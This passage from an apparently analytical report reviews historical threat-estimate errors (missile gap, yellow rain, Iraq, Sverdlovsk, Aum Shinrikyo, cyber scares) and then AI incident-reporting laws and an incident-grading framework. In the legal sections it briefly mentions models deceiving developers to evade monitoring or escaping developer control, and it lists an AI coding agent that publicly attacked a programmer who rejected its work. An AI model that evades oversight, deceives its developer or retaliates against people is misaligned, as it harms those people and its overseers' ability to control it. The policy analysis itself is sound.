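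Later estimates counted launchers and tried to forecast what the Soviets would probably do. The figures below come from Bird and Bird's collection and from the September 1961 estimate, which the Office of the Historian published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: CIA or majority | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: CIA or majority | Mid-1963: Air Force |
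|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between about 50 and 200 | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **91** | **91** |

There was little evidence behind the early rows. In February 1960, Roland Inlow of the CIA reported that analysts had not identified any ICBM launch sites in the field. A working group then reviewed about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the known test range and rated four others as possible and none as probable. Soviet engineers were also testing fewer missiles than expected. A panel of experts had predicted 20 to 30 more launches by July 1959 but had counted 15 by August.

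The Air Force explained the missing launch sites by arguing that American spy planes had not photographed enough of the Soviet Union. But Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been easy to detect. The majority still expected a large force, because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM and analysts assumed they would deploy it widely. In fact, Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller model.

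Better evidence ended the dispute. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing when he boasted of mass-producing missiles. By September analysts had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and their forecast for mid-1963 proved accurate. The new evidence lowered some figures but supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

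By then the alarm had affected both budgets and an election. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, preferring the Air Force's figures to the lower ones from Eisenhower's officials. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the popular story that Kennedy was not told the truth until he took office.

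Kennedy also supported the Minuteman missile, according to the National Park Service, and the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers by 1967. It is hard to say how many of them were built because of the supposed missile gap, since the estimate behind it was discredited in 1961. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, gave another reason for a large force in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, where he said that security depended on planning for a "worst plausible case" (McNamara, 1967). That rule is defensible for planning, but it leads to overstated threats when someone presents the worst case as a forecast.

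The Air Force stood to gain money from a large Soviet threat. But the Army and Navy, whose estimates came closest to the truth, competed with it for the same budget and had a reason to guess low, so their accuracy doesn't show that they were impartial. In WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said that the Air Force had misinterpreted scarce data without meaning to mislead anyone. But in a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he called the missile gap a myth that "did great harm".

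### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. Refugees had described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and left people bleeding and vomiting. Many of the refugees were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) puts the alleged toll in Laos up to December 1981 at 260 incidents and at least 6,500 deaths.

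US officials based their charge that "yellow rain" was a toxin weapon on refugees' accounts, samples of the yellow material and laboratory reports of toxins. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reviews all three using declassified telegrams. Meselson and Robinson were leading critics of the charge, but much of their evidence comes from the US government's own investigators.

The samples were the first evidence to prove unreliable. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined one under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples of yellow spots and powders, and all consisted mainly of pollen. US officials replied that the attackers had added pollen to help the poison stay in the lungs, and an intelligence analyst called the combination a "clever,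 clever mixture".

That explanation did not fit the pollen, which came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and differed from spot to spot, even on the same leaf. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand, recognised the spots as bee faeces. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched wild bees fly almost too high to see and cover an acre or more with yellow spots. Chinese scientists had published the bee explanation in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province feared that aircraft were spraying poison.

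The laboratory results were no firmer:

| Laboratory | What it tested | Positive for the toxins |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota, for the US government | About 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims | Nearly 40% |
| The same laboratory | Blood and urine from 146 people identified as controls | 24 people (16%) |
| US Army laboratory in Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
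| Porton Down | About 50 environmental and 20 biomedical samples | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 samples | None |

The Minnesota laboratory had handled large amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces could have contaminated its tests. Alleged victims tested positive more often than the controls, but the refugees gave samples weeks after the alleged attacks, and an Army study of monkeys found that blood tests could detect the poisoning only within about six hours. Contamination, or mouldy food eaten shortly before the test, would explain a positive result better than an attack weeks earlier. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decomposed before the other laboratories looked for them. Meselson and Robinson found no experiment to support this for the environmental samples.

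The interviews were unreliable because of how officials conducted them. In 1979 a US Army team's interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and the questionnaire opened by asking about their health "prior to this incident". From 1983 a joint State and Defense Department team used better methods, interviewing people again and checking their accounts against their neighbours'. A man who had said he saw attacks now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, and had seen none.

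In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information from Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government never publicly acknowledged this. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the government had already used the yellow rain accusation in diplomacy and repeated it in reports to Congress on Soviet treaty violations from 1984 to 1987. A 1984 news story, Papers Past's *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, quotes an unnamed official's concession that bees might account for some samples, but no retraction. Tucker found that the United States still had not withdrawn the accusation in 2001.

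Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons other than riot-control agents in Laos or Cambodia. Their evidence discredits the official case but cannot settle each of the roughly 400 alleged attacks. Some scholars and refugees still reject the bee explanation. The Hmong had certainly suffered bombardment, disease and flight, but like Ruth, they could have been mistaken about the cause of the harm.

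Haig presented weak evidence as proof when he first made the charge. Later repetitions of the charge were more clearly overstated, because by then the government's own laboratories and field team had failed to confirm it.

### Iraq's weapons programmes

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Congress authorised the use of force that month, and a US-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no stockpiles.

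A presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman investigated the failure. By its own account, the WMD Commission had unrestricted access to the documents the agencies had used. In March 2005 it concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about these weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. It faulted them for collecting little good information, making serious errors in analysing it, and not making clear how much they were assuming (Salon, 2005).

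The case of the informant known as Curveball shows all three faults. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, and US analysts relied heavily on his story although their agencies had not questioned him directly. He later admitted making up the story.

Analysts had reason for suspicion before the war, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden programmes from inspectors and obstructed their work. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion. The evidence changed before the invasion. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles.

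According to Time's *no holds barred*, the commission found that the administration had not pressured analysts, but it did not address whether senior officials had exaggerated what the analysts wrote. AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers, notes that the commission was asked to assess the agencies' performance, not the decision to attack, so its report can't rule out exaggeration by politicians. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee did examine politicians' speeches and found that several statements went beyond the intelligence or contradicted it.

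### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that staff at a military anthrax plant had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and spores drifted over the neighbourhood. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

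Even the severity of this anthrax outbreak is uncertain. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, witnesses put the toll at about 105, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which uses the outbreak to test a disease-warning system, counts 77 confirmed cases of inhalational anthrax and 68 deaths.

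US officials suspected an accident and questioned Moscow about it in 1980, but they had no access to the patients or the bodies. The type of disease would have helped settle the matter, since eating infected meat causes anthrax of the gut and breathing in spores causes it in the chest. Local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, and they published their findings in 1993. The next year, Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on 2 April 1979.

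Meselson had earlier considered the meat explanation plausible. His excellent record on yellow rain did not make him right about Sverdlovsk. By this report's standard, Soviet officials who knew about the release were guilty of deflation, but outsiders who stayed open to the meat explanation were not necessarily guilty of it, because the decisive evidence was hidden from them.

No country took a formal complaint to the UN Security Council, and the Soviet programme continued. It employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Meselson and Robinson accept that the programme was massive but know of no evidence that it included the toxins in Haig's accusation. In the early 1980s, the US government was therefore overstating one Soviet biological threat while underestimating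 another.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The understatement was mostly a failure to act on warnings in time, since no authority had publicly declared the group harmless.

There were several warnings before Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. In June 1994, a release of sarin in the city of Matsumoto killed seven people and injured hundreds. Police focused at first on a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was gravely ill. That November, investigators found chemical traces of sarin production in soil near an Aum compound, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. Police planned a large raid for 22 March, but Aum's leaders learned that a raid was coming and attacked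 on 20 March.

Police had reasons for caution. They lacked direct proof, Japanese law protected religious organisations, and wrongly raiding one would have done serious harm. But the soil evidence made the threat much more likely to be real than an ordinary rumour would have, and the possible harm was enormous. Postal checks or a smaller search might have been justified long before the evidence was strong enough for an arrest.

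The group attracted almost no attention abroad. US Senate investigators found in October 1995 that American agencies had barely noticed it before the attack, even though it was openly hostile to the United States and active in several countries.

After the attack, some commentators made the opposite error and took it as proof that any determined group could make weapons of mass destruction. In a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, Richard Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's biological programme had failed despite ample money and trained scientists, while its chemical programme had partly succeeded. A genetic study identified the anthrax that the group released in 1993 as a strain used in animal vaccines, which explains why nobody is known to have fallen ill from it.

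### Three water and power scares

Early reports of cyberattacks often depend on one suspicious trace, such as a login from abroad. In three American cases, investigators later found an innocent explanation or could not confirm an attack.

| | Curran-Gardner water district, Illinois, 2011 | Burlington Electric, Vermont, 2016 | Oldsmar water plant, Florida, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Hackers in Russia had destroyed a pump | Russian hackers had penetrated the power grid | An intruder had tried to poison the water |
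| **Evidence then** | A login from Russia, five months before the pump failed | One laptop had contacted an internet address on a federal warning list | An operator saw the pointer move and a chemical setting jump |
| **Response** | A state intelligence centre issued an alert, and federal agencies investigated | Vermont politicians condemned Russia | The sheriff held a press conference, and federal agencies warned other utilities |
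| **Later evidence** | A contractor had logged in while on holiday; investigators found no intrusion | The laptop was not connected to the grid, and ordinary web traffic could explain the contact | The FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion; a former city manager blamed probable staff error |

In Illinois, the evidence needed to correct the claim was easy to get. The login carried the contractor's username, and he later said that a phone call to him would have cleared it up. The intelligence centre instead mistook two real events, a foreign login and a broken pump, for an attack.

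The Burlington case began with a list of indicators of compromise, the kind of technical traces that critics later wanted Anthropic to publish. The list helped the utility find the laptop, but many people use the same internet addresses for innocent reasons, so a match is only a reason to investigate. *The Washington Post* reported the match as a break-in before the investigation was complete and corrected its story within days.

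The Oldsmar case should still be treated as unresolved. The lack of a confirmed intrusion doesn't prove that an employee made a mistake, and the operator did see the setting change. He reversed it immediately, and officials said other safeguards would have caught the problem before the water reached homes. If there was an intruder, the event was a near miss whose potential harm depended on whether those safeguards worked. The federal advice to secure remote access was sensible either way.

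Hackers do attack power grids, however. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and they caused another outage there two weeks before the Burlington story appeared.

### How one survey answer becomes $10 billion

In 2009 the security company McAfee announced that cybercrime and data loss had cost businesses about $1 trillion in a year. The figure came from a press release accompanying a survey of several hundred companies. In the survey report, these companies estimated that they had lost $4.6 billion in intellectual property and spent $600 million on repairs, and McAfee extrapolated from those estimates to the whole world. President Barack Obama cited the $1 trillion figure in a speech that May, and other officials repeated it for years when arguing for stronger cybersecurity. When ProPublica examined the figure in 2012, some academics who had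 contributed to the report objected to McAfee's number.

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, explained the wider problem in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). A typical survey estimates a national loss like this:

**estimated total = (population ÷ number of respondents) × sum of reported losses**

If a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses for a population of 200 million, each person's answer is multiplied by 200,000. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the total.

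Suppose 20 of the 1,000 respondents truthfully report losing $500 each. Scaled up to a population of 200 million, their $10,000 becomes an estimate of $2 billion. If one other person invents or misremembers a $50,000 loss, the estimate rises to $12 billion, $10 billion of which comes from one unchecked answer. Most people have lost nothing to cybercrime and can't report a negative loss, so their errors can only raise the estimate, whereas false answers in opposite directions can partly cancel out in a survey about voting.

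A larger sample reduces the multiplier but doesn't remove this upward bias. Even if everyone surveyed answers honestly, the estimate may not be good, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. The estimate will be far too low if the survey misses all of them and far too high if it happens to include one.

The FBI's complaint totals avoid this problem because the FBI adds up complaints without multiplying them. Ruth's complaint overstated her final loss by $7,000, which raises the FBI's total by the same amount, whereas that error in a survey of 1,000 people would add $1.4 billion to the national estimate. A grader who sees a national loss figure should therefore ask how many respondents reported losses, how much the largest few contributed and whether anyone verified the reported losses.

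### Why people overstate and miss threats

In *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. The definition used here is broader because it also covers honest mistakes. The book groups explanations for threat inflation into pressures from the international system, psychology, domestic politics, and the ideas through which a society understands danger.

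Domestic interests explain the missile gap better than they explain the other cases. The Air Force wanted missiles, Democrats wanted to win an election, and high estimates of Soviet missiles helped both. Interests explain much less about the Illinois pump, where the intelligence centre gained little from an alert that was discredited within weeks. A motive is also easy to find after the event, since almost any agency can use a threat to ask for money.

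Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article on the Iraq war emphasised the government's control of secret information, which made it hard for outsiders to challenge official claims. The yellow rain case supports this, because the field team's doubts stayed classified. The missile gap partly contradicts it, because President Eisenhower was less alarmed than his opponents, but secrecy prevented him from using the best evidence against them. Secrecy can therefore protect an inflated claim whether it comes from the government or its opponents.

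Expectations influenced how people read the evidence in nearly every case. When its forecast of Soviet bombers proved wrong, the Air Force predicted a missile buildup instead, because it remained sure of Soviet aims. When pollen was found in yellow rain samples, US analysts explained it as part of the weapon. Expectations can also make people miss threats. After the sarin attack in Matsumoto, police pursued an ordinary resident, a more familiar kind of suspect than a religious group with its own chemical plant.

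Research on warning failure begins with Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which argues that useful signals get lost among irrelevant ones. This only partly describes Aum, because a newspaper had published the crucial signal by early 1995. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that leaders' failure to act on warnings often causes more trouble than a lack of warnings, and Aum fits his account better. Neither theory explains Sverdlovsk well, because the Soviet government hid the evidence and denied that it had a weapons programme. Soviet deception had earlier made a threat look larger than it was, when Khrushchev boasted to hide weakness.

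Many of these disagreements become clearer if a grader separates poor evidence from poor use of the evidence available.

| Case | Missing evidence | Poor use of what people had |
|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Photographs of most possible launch areas | Politicians treated Soviet capacity as a forecast |
| Yellow rain | A recovered munition or a confirmed toxin | Officials repeated the charge after their own tests failed to support it |
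| Iraq | Reliable sources inside the country | Analysts left major assumptions unstated |
| Sverdlovsk | Patients, tissue and hospital records | Soviet officials concealed what they knew |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Direct proof of the group's plans | Police were slow to act on the soil samples |
| Illinois pump | Almost nothing that a phone call could not supply | An intelligence centre reported a coincidence as an attack |
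| $1 trillion estimate | Verified losses from a representative sample | McAfee and public officials gave a rough extrapolation as a fact |

Different causes of error need different remedies. More satellites helped correct the missile gap estimates, but another laboratory would not have corrected the yellow rain claims once officials had stopped accepting negative results. Clearer wording would have improved the Iraq estimate, but it would not have revealed whether the weapons existed. It also could not have exposed the source Curveball, because that required someone to question him.

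### What famous failures leave out

Historians and official inquiries choose these cases because something went wrong. The cases can therefore show how errors happen, but not how often they happen or whether overstatement is more common than understatement. If a list has seven overstated threats and two understated ones, that ratio reflects the compiler's choices.

Suppose an agency overstates 100 threats and understates another 100. Inquiries examine 30 of the overstatements, because those led to wars or wasted budgets, but only 10 of the understatements, because nobody discovered most of the others. A historian who counted inquiries would conclude that overstatement was three times as common, when the two were equally common. Counting inquiries could instead make understatement look more common, if surprise attacks attract more inquiries than wasted money does.

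Studying only failed estimates can also make sound methods look faulty, and might lead someone to conclude wrongly that analysts should never extrapolate. The wrong estimates of Soviet missiles relied on incomplete coverage, analogies with American programmes and guesses about Soviet intentions. The September 1961 estimate relied on the same things, yet it correctly predicted the mid-1963 force by extrapolating from coverage of little more than half of the most likely areas.

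A fairer test compares failures with successes, as Erik Dahl did in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), which includes terrorist plots that authorities stopped. He found that warnings about a particular plot, received by leaders willing to listen, were more useful than general warnings about a growing danger. This comparison is still imperfect, because authorities may keep successes secret, and a plot that police stop early may never have been capable of causing much harm.

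Successful prevention can also make a correct warning look exaggerated. If police had raided Aum's compound in January 1995 and prevented the Tokyo subway attack, critics could have called the raid an overreaction against a religious minority, and its defenders would have had no attack to cite in response.

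## Legal reporting thresholds and emergency severity scales

In early 1995, Japanese police had to judge for themselves how much evidence justified a search of Aum's compound. Legislators have begun to define in advance which events AI companies must report to the government and how soon. Officials who deal with nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, bank outages and epidemics have used similar thresholds for years.

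### California, New York and Illinois

All three states regulate developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of California's law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
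2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are almost identical.

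Most serious misuse would have to qualify as a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
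- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Few known cases come close to meeting the legal threshold. In the espionage case that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people approved the main steps and nobody reported deaths or a billion-dollar loss. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was well above the financial threshold, but people directed it, so it would probably fail the test of "no meaningful human oversight". A smaller attack might still qualify if a court decided that a catastrophic risk had "materialised" even though fewer than 50 people were hurt, but the more natural reading requires harm on the full scale.

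The laws also set a crude baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore defend its model by showing that the same information is in a library book, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. The exclusion covers only information, and not the labour that makes up much of what AI adds to hacking and fraud.

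| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Clock starts when the developer** | Discovers the incident | Determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred | Reasonably believes that an incident has occurred |
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
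| **Report goes to** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |

The starting dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Reports under the 24-hour rule go to the appropriate police or safety authority.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets California's rule as applying only once an incident has definitely happened. Suppose a developer suspects on 1 March that stolen weights led to someone's injury, and confirms it on 1 April. On that interpretation, the developer would have to report to California by 16 April and to New York by 4 March. New York's rule lowers the standard of proof, but the developer must still believe that an injury has happened, so expecting an imminent injury is not enough.

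Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency. Auditors will examine a company's procedures for handling incidents but need not check whether it reported each one, because incident reports are in a different part of the act.

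Few outsiders will see the reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. State officials may pass individual reports to other authorities, but researchers comparing cases will have to rely on the sources already described.

### The European Union's two reporting duties

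The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It sets no minimum death toll or financial loss.

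Two groups of companies must report such incidents. The first is providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or control safety features of machines. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

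Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, amendments postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, including those for deciding which systems are high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those in already regulated products. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, some reports go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

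The duty in Article 55 matters more for misuse. Since August 2025, it has applied to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days for companies that sign it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

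The table applies the laws' wording to common kinds of misuse. Courts and regulators have yet to test most of these readings.

| Misuse | Three US states | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scam using a cloned voice | Outside, because the loss is far below $1 billion | Outside, because voice tools are not normally high-risk | Outside, unless a covered model led to serious harm |
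| A break-in that people direct | Outside, because people oversee the model | Normally outside | Covered if it leads to serious harm |
| Political propaganda | Outside, because it rarely causes injury or property loss | Normally outside | Covered only if it breaches obligations on fundamental rights |
| Sexual deepfakes | Outside, for the same reason | Normally outside | Possibly covered, as a breach of rights |
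| A weapons plot that police stop | Outside, because nobody was harmed | Outside | Outside, because no harm resulted |

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria like these detect the incidents they are meant to catch. Their own framework is designed to identify incidents that need an international response. A grader takes each incident through eight criteria in order:

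1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the incident involve AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, the grader escalates it at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the grader assesses them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a severity scale based on MIT's?
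6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The possible outcomes are "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support; and "discard", which means no international response is needed.

| Outcome | Incidents |
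|---|---|
| **Escalate (5)** | The 2025 espionage campaign; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; fake news funded by Russian military intelligence; a pro-Russian network of over 280 websites that planted material in AI training data |
| **Alert (2)** | An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
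| **Discard (3)** | An alleged ricin plot in India; reported Israeli use of AI to select military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

About half of these are cases of misuse, or alleged misuse, as defined here. The others include psychological harm to chatbot users, which nobody set out to cause, and the Moltbook database, which security researchers found before it led to serious harm. The framework leaves out intent. Gomez and colleagues reasoned that investigators rarely know the intent when they must first decide how to respond, and that a dangerous disease outbreak needs the same international response whether it is natural or deliberate.

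### Why the ricin plot dropped out

Indian authorities said they had disrupted a plot to use ricin, a poison. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. The case therefore failed the first criterion, so the grader did not apply the third, which requires immediate escalation of cases where AI helped with a chemical or biological weapon.

Discarding the case is reasonable if it means only that there was no established AI incident to coordinate. Indian police could still investigate the plot. But the criteria are ordered so that a case is treated as needing no response when AI involvement is unknown. This is the same mistake as entering zero for an unknown value in a risk score that multiplies its factors. The framework allows for different levels of confidence about AI's role, so the case could have stayed open until someone examined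 the suspects' devices.

The suspects' training is a reason to expect a smaller counterfactual contribution from AI, but it is not evidence of whether they used AI.

### Level 3 in several categories, level 4 in none

At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, some of them of children. At that rate, it would produce a million in just over six days. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity. When they assessed the images together, the case reached level 3 in several categories but still reached level 4 in none.

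The psychological harm case had the same result. The severity scale describes deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions in some detail, but it has no good descriptions of distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. It also has no rule for combining categories.

Governments have treated sexual deepfakes as more serious than that score suggests. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make non-consensual sexual images, and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The ban covers products and uses but doesn't create a new duty to report incidents.

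The low scores also conflict with the published result. The framework escalates an incident only if it meets the third criterion, or if it both reaches level 4 and needs international coordination. The deepfake and psychological harm cases met neither condition on the quantified scale, yet Gomez and colleagues escalated both, writing elsewhere in the paper that the images reached level 4 or 5 in aggregate. By the written rule and the lower scores, both cases should have been alerts, leaving three escalations instead of five. The higher grades may be right, but they came from the assessors' judgement, and another team might have graded the cases differently.

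### Four weaknesses, and a check against the statute

Gomez and colleagues argue that EU and California rules usually don't require a company to report until harm has occurred, even when the company can see a serious danger but not its consequences. For instance, if the rocket group in Yemen had succeeded and never returned to Claude, Anthropic's logs might have contained no record of the launch.

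Their reading of SB 53 is broadly right, except that they say the theft of model weights must be reported if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The incident-reporting requirement mentions only death and bodily injury, so if thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the theft of the weights would not be reportable on that ground.

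The statute supports their claim that only the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, is reportable without confirmed harm. Because that category concerns a model's own behaviour, a developer need not report any misuse under SB 53 until it has caused harm. California has other sources of early warning. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the law protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger.

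SB 53 counts deaths and losses from "a single incident" but doesn't define the phrase. Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, steals $2,000 from each of a million people. The $2 billion loss is twice the threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but no theft comes near the threshold if each counts separately.

A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether a user's actions infringed EU obligations on fundamental rights, or whether harm to someone's health was "serious". California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to understand but far too high to cover moderate harm. A data breach that seriously distressed 10,000 people would not count.

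Reporting thresholds based on events are a poor fit for continuous harm. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of serious mental health problems in their use of ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, because it has no start date and no single event to report. A rule that treated it as an incident would always be triggered.

Many people have such problems whether or not they use a chatbot, so the 500,000 figure can't be read as a count of people ChatGPT harmed. Gomez and colleagues partly address this by proposing that AI companies could report an abnormal rise in a defined harm, just as banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. But a tolerance based on the current level would treat existing harm as normal, however bad it was. Companies would also have to agree on definitions and monitor continuously,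 which they do not yet do.

The test has limits, most of which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. They applied their own framework to ten incidents they had selected, and other assessors might have reached different results. They did not measure inter-rater agreement. Nearly all the incidents were prominent or alarming, so the test provides little evidence of how often the framework would mistakenly escalate an ordinary fraud. They assessed the laws as they stood in April 2026, before the EU's delay and the Illinois act.

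### What other fields grade, and who decides

| System | What officials or companies assess | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), 1 to 7 | Radiation released, damage inside the plant, and failed safeguards | The country where the event happened |
| US cyber incident scale, 0 to 5 | Likely effects on safety, security, the economy, civil liberties and public confidence | Federal agencies |
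| UK cyber incident categories, 6 to 1 | Who the victim is, and whether the harm is actual or threatened | The NCSC, working with law enforcement |
| EU financial rules | Clients affected, duration, countries and cost, among other things | The financial company, which reports to its regulator |
| World Health Organization (WHO) rules | The disease itself, or answers to four questions | Countries notify; the WHO's director-general declares emergencies |

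Ratings on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) can change a lot as evidence arrives. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant at level 4, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, so the last change mainly reflected better estimates of the release. France's nuclear regulator had publicly put the accident at level 6 on 15 March, which suggests that Japan could have warned of a higher rating sooner.

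Officials who give an incident a low early grade are not necessarily understating its severity if they label the grade provisional and state what they don't know. The grade becomes misleading when others repeat it as final. An AI incident grade therefore needs a date and a reason for each revision.

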